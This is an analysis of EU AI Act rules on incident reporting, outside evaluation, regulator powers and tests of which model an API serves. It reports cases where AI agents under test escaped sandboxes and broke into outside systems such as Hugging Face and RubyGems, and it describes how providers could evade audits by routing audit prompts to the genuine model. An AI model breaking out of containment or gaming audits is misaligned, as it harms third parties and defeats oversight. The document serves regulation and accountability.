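A company has twice as long to report a death as a breach, probably because a breach can still be spreading while the company investigates, and because the model's role in a death usually takes longer to establish.

The period begins when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be months after the harm. It runs in ordinary days, not the business days that the Code uses for Model Reports, and only exceptional circumstances justify missing it. The first report must contain, to the best of the provider's knowledge:

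1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model was involved;
5. what material shows the model's involvement;
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response; and
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

Later reports add a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. The provider must also describe related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. If it lacks some of this information, it notes the gap in the report.

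The provider sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The provider can cover several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadlines for the first of them. It must keep its records for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

Suppose the company behind Heron, the model in the earlier example, learns on Monday 21 June 2027 that criminals used the published prompt to break into a hospital's network and steal patient records. Its first report is due by Saturday 26 June. If it files that day, it must send updates by 24 July and 21 August. If it resolves the incident on 31 August, its final report is due by 30 October. It must keep any records it writes on 30 October until at least 30 October 2032.

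The provider has considerable influence over when an incident counts as resolved. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The provider does not have to show that the measures worked. A provider that declared an incident resolved too early would end the four-weekly updates, although the AI Office could still question the final report.

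### Near misses

Samwald and colleagues define a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Heron's filter failure of 10 June was plausibly a near miss before anyone was known to have exploited it. A provider must consider near misses when identifying risks, and a near miss may trigger a reassessment. But the provider has no deadline for reporting the near miss itself. The AI Office might learn of Heron's failure only when it received the updated Model Report, perhaps more than a month later.

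This delay matters because near misses can reveal a danger before it harms anyone. Suppose each dangerous situation has a one-in-50 chance of ending in a serious incident. A provider that had 20 of them would still have a 67% chance (0.98^20) of having no serious incident to report. If five providers each had 20 such situations, all of the same kind, there would be an 87% chance of at least one serious incident among them, but no provider would see the whole pattern. The AI Office could see it if all five had to report their near misses.

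The drafters had some reason not to set a deadline. The definition of a near miss does not specify how close to harm a situation must come, so a provider that blocks thousands of attempted attacks a day could call every one a near miss. Reporting them all would make the important cases hard to find. A narrower duty could cover only situations where the safeguards failed and luck or an outsider prevented harm.

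### The breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally when they broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed the breach to the public and the AI Office. *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne* (Pană, 2026) covered the incident in Romania on 22 July. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

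Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which seems to contradict his complaint. Both can be true. Euractiv does not date the notification, and a company could publish a blog post on the second day, file its report on the fifth, and still meet the Code's deadline. Reports to the AI Office are also confidential, so members of the Parliament could have first learned of the breach from public sources even if the AI Office already knew.

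The notification therefore doesn't address Benifei's complaint if he meant that regulators should hear first. Judging whether OpenAI was late under the Code requires the date it became aware of its models' involvement and the date of the notification, and the date of the blog post establishes neither.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the Office had judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. That day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, confirmed in Dublin that the Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. She did not name any companies, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Five days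 earlier, she had told the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In November, a Commission spokesperson described further questions to the two companies. According to Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission did not assume it had heard of them all.

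Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. By 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or found that either company broke the law, although some news reports have called this an investigation since October. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds an infringement.

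### Does the Act apply to tests before release?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that this covers both cases. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, quotes him as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the law never anticipated agents escaping during tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company whose agent escapes has put it into service.

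The Act's structure gives some support to this argument. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), describes the Act as product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market. A company that tests a model in its own laboratory has not yet offered anyone a product. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic did not plan to test their models on other organisations' systems.

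One of the Commission's two ways to answer relies on the effects of the escape. A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and that the Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU. The focus on effects explains why the Commission has asked where the incidents affected the EU.

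Losing control of a product is not the same as placing it on the market, so the Commission would have to show that an effect on the market is enough to end the exclusion. The text of Article 2(8) does not state this. The comparison still has intuitive appeal, because the people whose systems a model breaks into are no better off if it was still being tested.

The other answer is that the companies may have infringed the rules before the escape, by failing to foresee and prevent it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be evidence of that failure. Article 55 supports this argument because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The Commission told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large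 pre-training run until its retirement.

This is the stronger of the Commission's arguments, in part because it does not depend on treating an escape as a release. It would also cover an escape that harmed nobody in the EU. But Article 2(8) excludes testing from the whole Act, including Article 55, so the Commission would have to explain what the exclusion still covers if the duty to assess risk already applies during development. It might reply that the exclusion protects the experiments themselves, while a provider that already has models on the EU market must still manage the risks of developing the next one.

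The Commission's case would be easier to make if the model under test were a version of one already on sale, because the Code often counts the two as one model. Commitment 9 also covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. Because OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, they would find it harder to argue that nobody expected them to report incidents during tests, but a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of the Act.

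A separate disagreement concerns the duty to report. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the Hugging Face breach, because the breach caused none of the listed harms. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission could therefore win the argument about testing, or find that a company such as OpenAI assessed the risk badly, without showing that the company had to file a report.

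### Whether the duty produces reports

Euractiv describes three incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The company formally reported only one of them, the Hugging Face breach. In another, the agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. The third involved RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download software. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), the registry had to delete over 500 malicious files and accepted no new accounts for four days in May.

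Independent security researchers made the RubyGems incident public about four months later. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the platform, but said they had done so for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about the incident but had not sent a formal report.

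Soares describes this as a failure to submit a report that the Act requires. That may be right, but it assumes an answer to the disputed questions about the definition and the research exclusion. Euractiv concludes more cautiously that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. One report for three incidents is worrying, but three cases are too few to establish a rate of non-compliance, and the two unreported incidents may not have been reportable.

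Nobody has a good estimate of how many AI incidents go unreported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025, so there are few official figures. Public databases depend heavily on news coverage and volunteers, and usually miss incidents that companies don't disclose. A database may grow because incidents are becoming more common or because journalists are paying more attention.

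The AI Office could roughly estimate the total number of serious incidents by comparing the reports it receives from companies with a public incident database. Suppose the database contained 40 serious incidents in a year, companies had reported ten, and five appeared on both lists. Companies would have reported five of the 40 incidents in the database, or one in eight. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 80, of which 35 would be on neither list. The true total would probably be higher, because dramatic incidents are more likely to be both covered by journalists and formally reported, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

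Even when an incident is discovered, the people affected may not hear about it for a long time. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The Code's short first report, with details to follow, is a sensible remedy for this kind of delay.

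Google took nearly two months to tell the public that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. This delay is weaker evidence about the Code, which requires companies to report incidents to authorities, not to the public. A company can therefore meet every deadline in Commitment 9 without telling its customers about an incident.

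A company may also fail to report incidents because it hasn't looked for them. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found only four cases. A company that searches less thoroughly becomes aware of fewer incidents and has fewer deadlines to meet. The Code requires providers to keep track of incidents, which rules out deliberate ignorance, but it does not set a minimum amount of searching. Bot Mutiny reports that the Scientific Panel's experts also worry that many incidents go unreported.

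Fear of liability gives companies another reason to stay silent. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach, asking the court to stop the company's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to write down as little as possible about an incident that could lead to such a case.

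To reduce this fear, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission makes the same point about its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This helps a company that worries about how a report will look, but it helps much less with the facts inside the report, because it doesn't grant immunity. For example, a root-cause analysis might show that engineers knowingly used an insecure test environment, which a claimant would want to prove.

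The rules on compensation in Europe are also uncertain. Gori points out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. It is unclear whether an AI company could rely on this defence without showing what it had done to prevent the escape. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation on who should pay when AI systems cause harm, including during testing.

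Legislators could encourage reporting by barring claimants from using the reports in court. Companies would write more candidly, but victims might lose the best evidence of what happened to them. A narrower rule could protect only the report and leave the underlying logs and emails available to a court. This would keep most of the benefit for victims but would probably reassure companies less.

Liability can also encourage reporting if hiding an incident costs more than disclosing it. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company €5 million in legal fees, lost business and closer scrutiny, while being found to have hidden it would cost €50 million. Staying silent is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If a larger fine raised the cost of discovery to €100 million, that threshold would fall to 5%.

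The calculation depends as much on the chance of discovery as on the fine, because a company that expects nobody to find out has little reason to fear either figure. Independent researchers exposed the RubyGems incident, and employees could expose others through the confidential whistleblowing tool that Yicai describes. But both are unlikely to expose an incident that leaves no trace outside the company and that only a few employees know about.

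## Who checks the provider's evidence

Almost everything the AI Office learns about a model's risks comes from the provider, the company that sells the model. The provider chooses most of the tests, runs them, searches its own logs and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Verification means someone else checks whether the provider's claims are true. People often use the word more loosely, for anything from an internal review to a Commission investigation, although these confirm quite different claims.

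### What each kind of check can confirm

Suppose the company claims in its Model Report that Heron solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, that the company reran those tasks every month as it promised in its Framework, and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Kind of check | Who does it | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal assurance | Company staff who did not do the original work | The report matches the company's records | Whether outsiders can rely on the company |
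| External evaluation | Testers independent of the company | Heron scores about 40% when they test it | Whether the company followed its Framework |
| Audit of procedures | An auditor who can see records and question staff | The monthly tests took place | Whether the tests were any good |
| Evaluation by the regulator | The AI Office, or experts it appoints | The company has met its legal duties | Anything the office lacks the time or skill to examine |

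The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists assurance as one of four responsibilities a company must assign under Measure 8.1 of the Code, along with oversight, ownership, and support and monitoring. Internal reviewers can see far more than outsiders can, but they work for the same company as the people whose work they check.

External testers can refute a claim more easily than they can confirm it. If they get Heron to solve 63% of the tasks, the company's figure is wrong and Heron has passed the 60% threshold for the higher risk tier. A result of 38% could mean that the company is right or that the testers had too little time. A result that matches the company's figure is therefore weaker evidence when the testers had limited access.

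An audit of procedures would catch a company that skipped its monthly tests, but not one that followed a bad procedure. The Code provides for independent reviews of a company's security but leaves the company to check regularly whether it followed its own Framework, so no outsider routinely confirms that the monthly tests took place. The AI Office could find out by asking for the records, and it could also question whether 60% was a sensible threshold.

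### Outside evaluators under the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent evaluators, as well as the company's own team, to test the model during the full assessment. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

The company has to give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, they can examine the model's internal calculations and its written reasoning, and test a version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version matters because evaluators may learn little about hacking ability from a model trained to refuse hacking requests.

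A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer", or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and failed to appoint any. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company whose search fails must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but the Code doesn't specify how much to allow. Poor terms may deter good evaluators from applying, so the AI Office would do well to look at the terms of the call as well as the number of replies.

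The Model Report must describe the access and resources that the evaluators received, unless they send this information to the AI Office themselves. It must also include any reports the evaluators have written, as far as confidentiality allows. The report contains five random samples of a test's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more so that it can check a surprising score without rerunning the test.

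After release, Measure 3.5 gives outsiders a chance to find what the assessment missed. The company must provide an "adequate number" of independent evaluators with free access to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market;
- that version's written reasoning, if available; and
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

Similarly safe models are again exempt. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it can apply stricter criteria to riskier kinds of access. For example, it might let 50 groups study the ordinary model but only three study the version without safeguards. The Code does not define an adequate number of evaluators.

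Researchers who attack a model's safeguards often break the provider's terms of use, and they may fear losing their accounts or being sued. The provider promises not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats, and they must follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing flaws. The wording seems to protect only independent external evaluators, so a customer who finds a flaw by accident cannot safely rely on it.

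Under that procedure, the company may delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings. If such evaluators reported Heron's filter failure of 10 June 2027, they could normally publish on 22 July. The company can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. This exception is reasonable for a flaw that takes two months to repair. It is harder to apply to a model that people have already downloaded, because the flaw may never be repaired and the company could ask for delays indefinitely.

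The Code also limits what the company may do with the evaluators' work. During the full assessment, the company may not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without permission. After release, it may use their results to assess and reduce risk, but may not train the model on the test data without permission, since that can raise the model's scores without making it safer.

Outside evaluators have typically had limited access, little technical information and little time. The Code's word "adequate" is open to dispute, but the Code is still specific enough to measure companies' practices against. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight companies, including Meta and three Chinese developers that have not signed the Code, with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5.

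### Why the drafting was contested

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, one of them devoted to independent external assessors. It called for outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. The final Code has ten commitments, none devoted to outside assessment, and Appendix 3.5 requires only outside evaluations of the model. An outsider must therefore test Heron, but need not judge whether the company's conclusion about its risk follows from the tests.

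Industry representatives wanted the drafters to go further and make outside assessment voluntary. They pointed out that the Act allows internal or external testing, and recital 114 does mention the two as alternatives. They also objected to detailed rules on testers' credentials. The final Code treats a doctorate or three years' relevant work experience only as an indication that someone is qualified.

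*The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) still singled out access for external evaluators as controversial. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote of difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints" in the chapter as a whole. The industry's reading of the recital is fair, but the objection is weaker because companies can decline to sign the code. A company that prefers internal testing can try to convince the AI Office that its tests are adequate.

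### The AI Office's powers and the people who use them

The Commission can demand evidence whether or not a company has signed the Code. Its powers over providers of general-purpose models form a rough ladder, from questions to fines:

1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.
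3. Under Article 93, it can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company can also be fined for refusing access to a model or giving misleading information, even if the model is safe. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93.

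Article 90 lets the Scientific Panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission can then use its powers, but the alert does not oblige it to. The panel's main contribution is that it can raise concerns without depending on the provider's own reporting.

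The Commission first used these powers in its requests for information of 24 August 2026. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor models after release. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she did not name the recipients but said some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

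Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request for information. But according to Euractiv, the Commission must first send a new request, and can fine the company if that also goes unanswered. Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which fits Euractiv's account of a milder first step. The Commission used the same power for its later requests about hacking incidents.

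The AI Office has few people to check providers' evidence. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 people across the whole office work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the size of the unit in July.

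The EU AI Office has also had vacancies in senior posts. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, though it had attracted specialists from Google and AISI. The Commission has since appointed Professor Abate, an engineer and computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The adviser supports the testing and evaluation of models.

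The AI Office is small and must rely on other people's tests, so it needs to know which evaluators to trust. On 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the experts liked the proposal overall but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and management independence. Making the scores public would also make it harder for a company to choose a weak evaluator and present the result as independent.

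The office is now looking at "embedded" evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could combine testing with an audit of procedures, for example by testing Heron and then looking in the company's files for the monthly results. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026 for a workshop in January 2027, asks how long the access should last, what companies may redact, whether a report should mark the redactions, and whether individual evaluators should rotate so that they don't grow too close to the company.

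### Is the company still serving the model it assessed?

Every test result comes from a particular version of a model. If the company later serves another version under the same name, the evidence may no longer apply, and a customer who sees only the model's text output cannot easily tell. The company might retrain the model, send some requests to a cheaper one, or store the model's parameters with less precision to save memory (quantisation). Most research on this problem concerns firms that host or resell other companies' models and could save money by cheating. A regulator checking the developer would face much the same problem.

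Asking a model for its name is not a reliable way to identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a hidden instruction to claim another identity usually made this check fail. They also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised copy, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

A better method builds on *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The auditor collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service, using the same prompts and settings. A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so the auditor tests whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution instead of expecting identical answers.

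It compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. The gap between the two sets, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is then:

gap = average match within the trusted set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match between the sets

Suppose each answer is either "yes" or "no". The trusted copy answers "yes" half the time, and the service answers "yes" 80% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.5, two from the service with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.5. The gap is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the service also answered "yes" half the time, the gap would be zero.

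With a limited number of answers, some gap will appear by chance. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the gap each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the service is running something different.

Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. In simulations, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantisation or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. It also detected a small amount of further training more than half the time. It almost always detected a swap for a completely different model, but the chance fell to about 75% for some swaps between models in Meta's Llama family.

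"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024. The outputs of 11 differed from those of the versions Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. The test can also detect harmless changes, so a difference does not show that a service was dishonest or unsafe. On a programming benchmark, larger differences in output correlated moderately with larger differences in accuracy (R² = 0.39).

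The test is also vulnerable to deliberate evasion. Cai and colleagues considered a provider that uses the cheap model for only some requests, which makes the two sets of answers more alike, and one that recognises likely audit questions and sends only those to the genuine model. Asking more questions of the same kind would not help against the second trick, since every answer would come from the genuine model. The auditor has to use accounts and prompts that look like ordinary use.

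Honest providers cause trouble as well. They choose different settings for randomness, penalise repetition or add standing instructions, usually without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by giving each answer a score:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

"Surprise" measures how unlikely each token in the answer is according to the claimed model. An answer from that model usually scores near zero, while one from another model may score much higher. Normal differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for any shift across the batch. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that with the genuine model's count under a range of normal settings.

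The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that appeared honest. When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In a comparison on short answers, an adapted version of the 2024 test detected none of the main substitutions at that rate.

With typical user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% substitution by the previous release of the same model when that release came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. This is particularly relevant to regulators because a developer that quietly served an older or slightly altered version of its own model might escape detection in the same way. The auditor also needs the claimed model's parameters, which are public for Llama but not for Claude or GPT.

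*KBF* (2026) offers a way round the second problem. It uses factual questions that the genuine model can only just answer, because a substitute will get a different share of them right. The auditor needs only earlier answers from a trusted source. The method caught all 155 substitutions in its main experiment without a false alarm. It also found that 7 of 28 unofficial resellers served models that did not match the ones they advertised, which were mostly expensive Claude models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) instead uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show their users.

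Passing such a test is weak evidence of honesty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the 2024 test to three resellers, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and does not certify that the service is faithful.

The AI Office could still use these methods cheaply. Independent evaluators could save a model's answers to a secret set of prompts when they test it before release, and the office could later send the same prompts to the public service through ordinary accounts. It would need a strict threshold, because testing one unchanged model every week at the 5% level would give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52). A failed test would justify a request for information under Article 91, but not a fine, because a new filter or standing instruction could also explain the difference.

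Stronger proof requires the company's cooperation. Some services report the probability of each token, which reveals much more than the text alone, but companies can withdraw that feature. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, which can produce a signed record of the exact parameter file it has loaded. An auditor could compare that record with one from the assessment. The Code lists such hardware among its measures against theft, so some companies may already have part of what they need. The record would not cover filters and instructions outside the parameter file unless the company included them.

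### The case against outside access

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators access. A rival could use a model's written reasoning to train its own model, and internal documents may describe products months from release. Confidentiality agreements address most of this concern, and evaluators can work on the company's own hardware so that little information leaves the company. Confidentiality is harder to handle when a finding is itself secret, such as a flaw in an unpublished training method. If the company redacts the finding, readers should at least learn that something is missing and whether it affects the conclusion.

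The security objection is stronger, because an attacker would want a version of the model without safeguards. If each evaluator had a 1% chance per year of letting that access leak, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 5% with five evaluators and 18% with 20. The Code allows fewer evaluators and tighter security for this kind of access. Given these risks, that seems right to me, because a second or third skilled team is likely to find much more than a twentieth team would.

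Working on the company's hardware reduces the risk further but makes it easier for the company to watch the tests, so the evaluators have to trust its promise not to.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they judge. An organisation that publishes a harsh report may worry that it won't get early access to the next model. Free access, published selection criteria and the ban on retaliation help after release, but they help less before it, when the company chooses its evaluators and can choose someone else next time. It would be very hard to prove that this was punishment. Under Article 92, the AI Office could reduce this dependence by appointing its own experts, who would not need the company's goodwill.

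There may also be too few qualified people. Suppose ten companies each release four models a year, and each model needs outside tests for the four risks on the Code's fixed list. A team that spends 20 business days on each evaluation can complete about 11 a year, so the 160 evaluations would occupy 15 teams full time, not counting six-month updates. Nineteen organisations attended the July workshop, so this seems possible but tight, especially as a team that knows hacking may know nothing about biology. Exemptions for similar models and shared test methods would reduce the load. Even if evaluators are scarce, outside evaluation should still go ahead, starting with the riskiest models.

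Outsiders do find things. In October 2026, for example, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

### Whether self-declaration is enough

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to the European Council, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as how much computing power a company used and how its model scored. They also urge the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

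The existing fines for misleading information deter lying only if a company thinks it might get caught, and they do nothing about honest mistakes. A company that tested Heron badly will report 40% in good faith, and nobody will learn that the real figure is 63% until someone else runs the test.

The AI Office can check a provider's evidence without repeating every test. Suppose a Model Report contains 50 test results, of which five are wrong. If the office reran ten of the tests, chosen at random, it would have a 69% chance of picking at least one with a wrong result. The provider would not know in advance which tests would be rerun, so it could not be careful with only those.

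## Should assessment after release be required at all?

Assessing a model again after release costs money, takes scarce experts away from other work and often means searching users' conversations. An old assessment may well be wrong, but that alone does not justify making companies do all this. The case for a requirement has four premises:

1. The risk from a model can rise after release, or turn out to have been higher all along than the provider thought.
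2. Evidence from real use can reveal this.
3. Once the provider knows, it can still prevent much of the harm.
4. Providers left alone would do too little, because other people bear much of the harm.

The argument for requiring assessment after release depends on all four claims. Discovering a danger does not help if nobody can reduce it, and a requirement is unnecessary if companies would do the work anyway. Even if all four claims are true, the harm prevented must outweigh the cost of the work.

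### Testing the premises

Almost everyone agrees that risk can change after release, because users give models better tools and attackers find ways around safeguards. They disagree about how often this happens without the provider noticing. Providers who commented on the draft Code mostly wanted to reassess after material changes rather than on fixed dates, and a company that adds a tool to its own model already knows that something has changed.

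Evidence from medicine offers some support for the view that assessment after release should not be required. South Korea has required drug companies to study certain medicines again after approval, and *Analysis of Mandatory Post-Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examines 24 of these studies. Of the 22 that measured effectiveness, none found results that differed significantly from those of the original trials, and the safety findings often added little. Reassessing an unchanged product will often find nothing new. But AI models change much more than medicines do, so the Korean result is a better argument against rigid schedules than against reassessment.

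Some researchers inside the industry defend the claim that evidence from use can reveal a danger. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, argues that testing before release must be combined with monitoring afterwards, because some harms come from complex interactions that appear only in use. It gives the example of heart muscle inflammation, a COVID-19 vaccine side effect. Reports to a US database helped uncover it, and officials then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for the group most affected, boys aged 12 to 17.

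Some harms also build up too slowly for any test before release to detect. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) lists emotional dependency and the loss of human skills among them, and proposes comparing users with others at a similar stage of development. Longer sessions might be a good sign in adults but a sign of dependency in teenagers, and an average over all users would hide the difference.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, are less confident that anyone can collect the necessary evidence. They distinguish data on where companies have built a model into products, how people use those products, and what harm results. Linking the three remains an open problem. For example, a provider may see that hospitals have started to use its model, and an incident database may list an injured patient, but nobody can easily connect the two.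 The second premise therefore holds well for common failures in a provider's own products, but much less well for rare or hidden misuse.

Whether the provider can still act depends mostly on where the model runs. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can switch off a dangerous tool for every customer within hours. Makers of physical products can't do this, but they can issue recalls. Weidinger and colleagues note that the US road safety agency had brought about the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. For models already downloaded, the third premise is mostly false, and reassessment helps mainly by warning potential victims and improving the next release.

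The fourth premise is about incentives. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the loss. The provider may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but only if somebody traces the attack to its model. A provider that delays an update to reassess the model may also lose business to a rival that doesn't delay.

Current practice fits this account. Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring after release as "largely voluntary, fragmented, and weakly standardised". *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Makers of medical products have stronger reasons than most to watch for failures. However, a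 company may monitor a product without filing a plan, and a tool that reads X-rays is very different from a general-purpose model.

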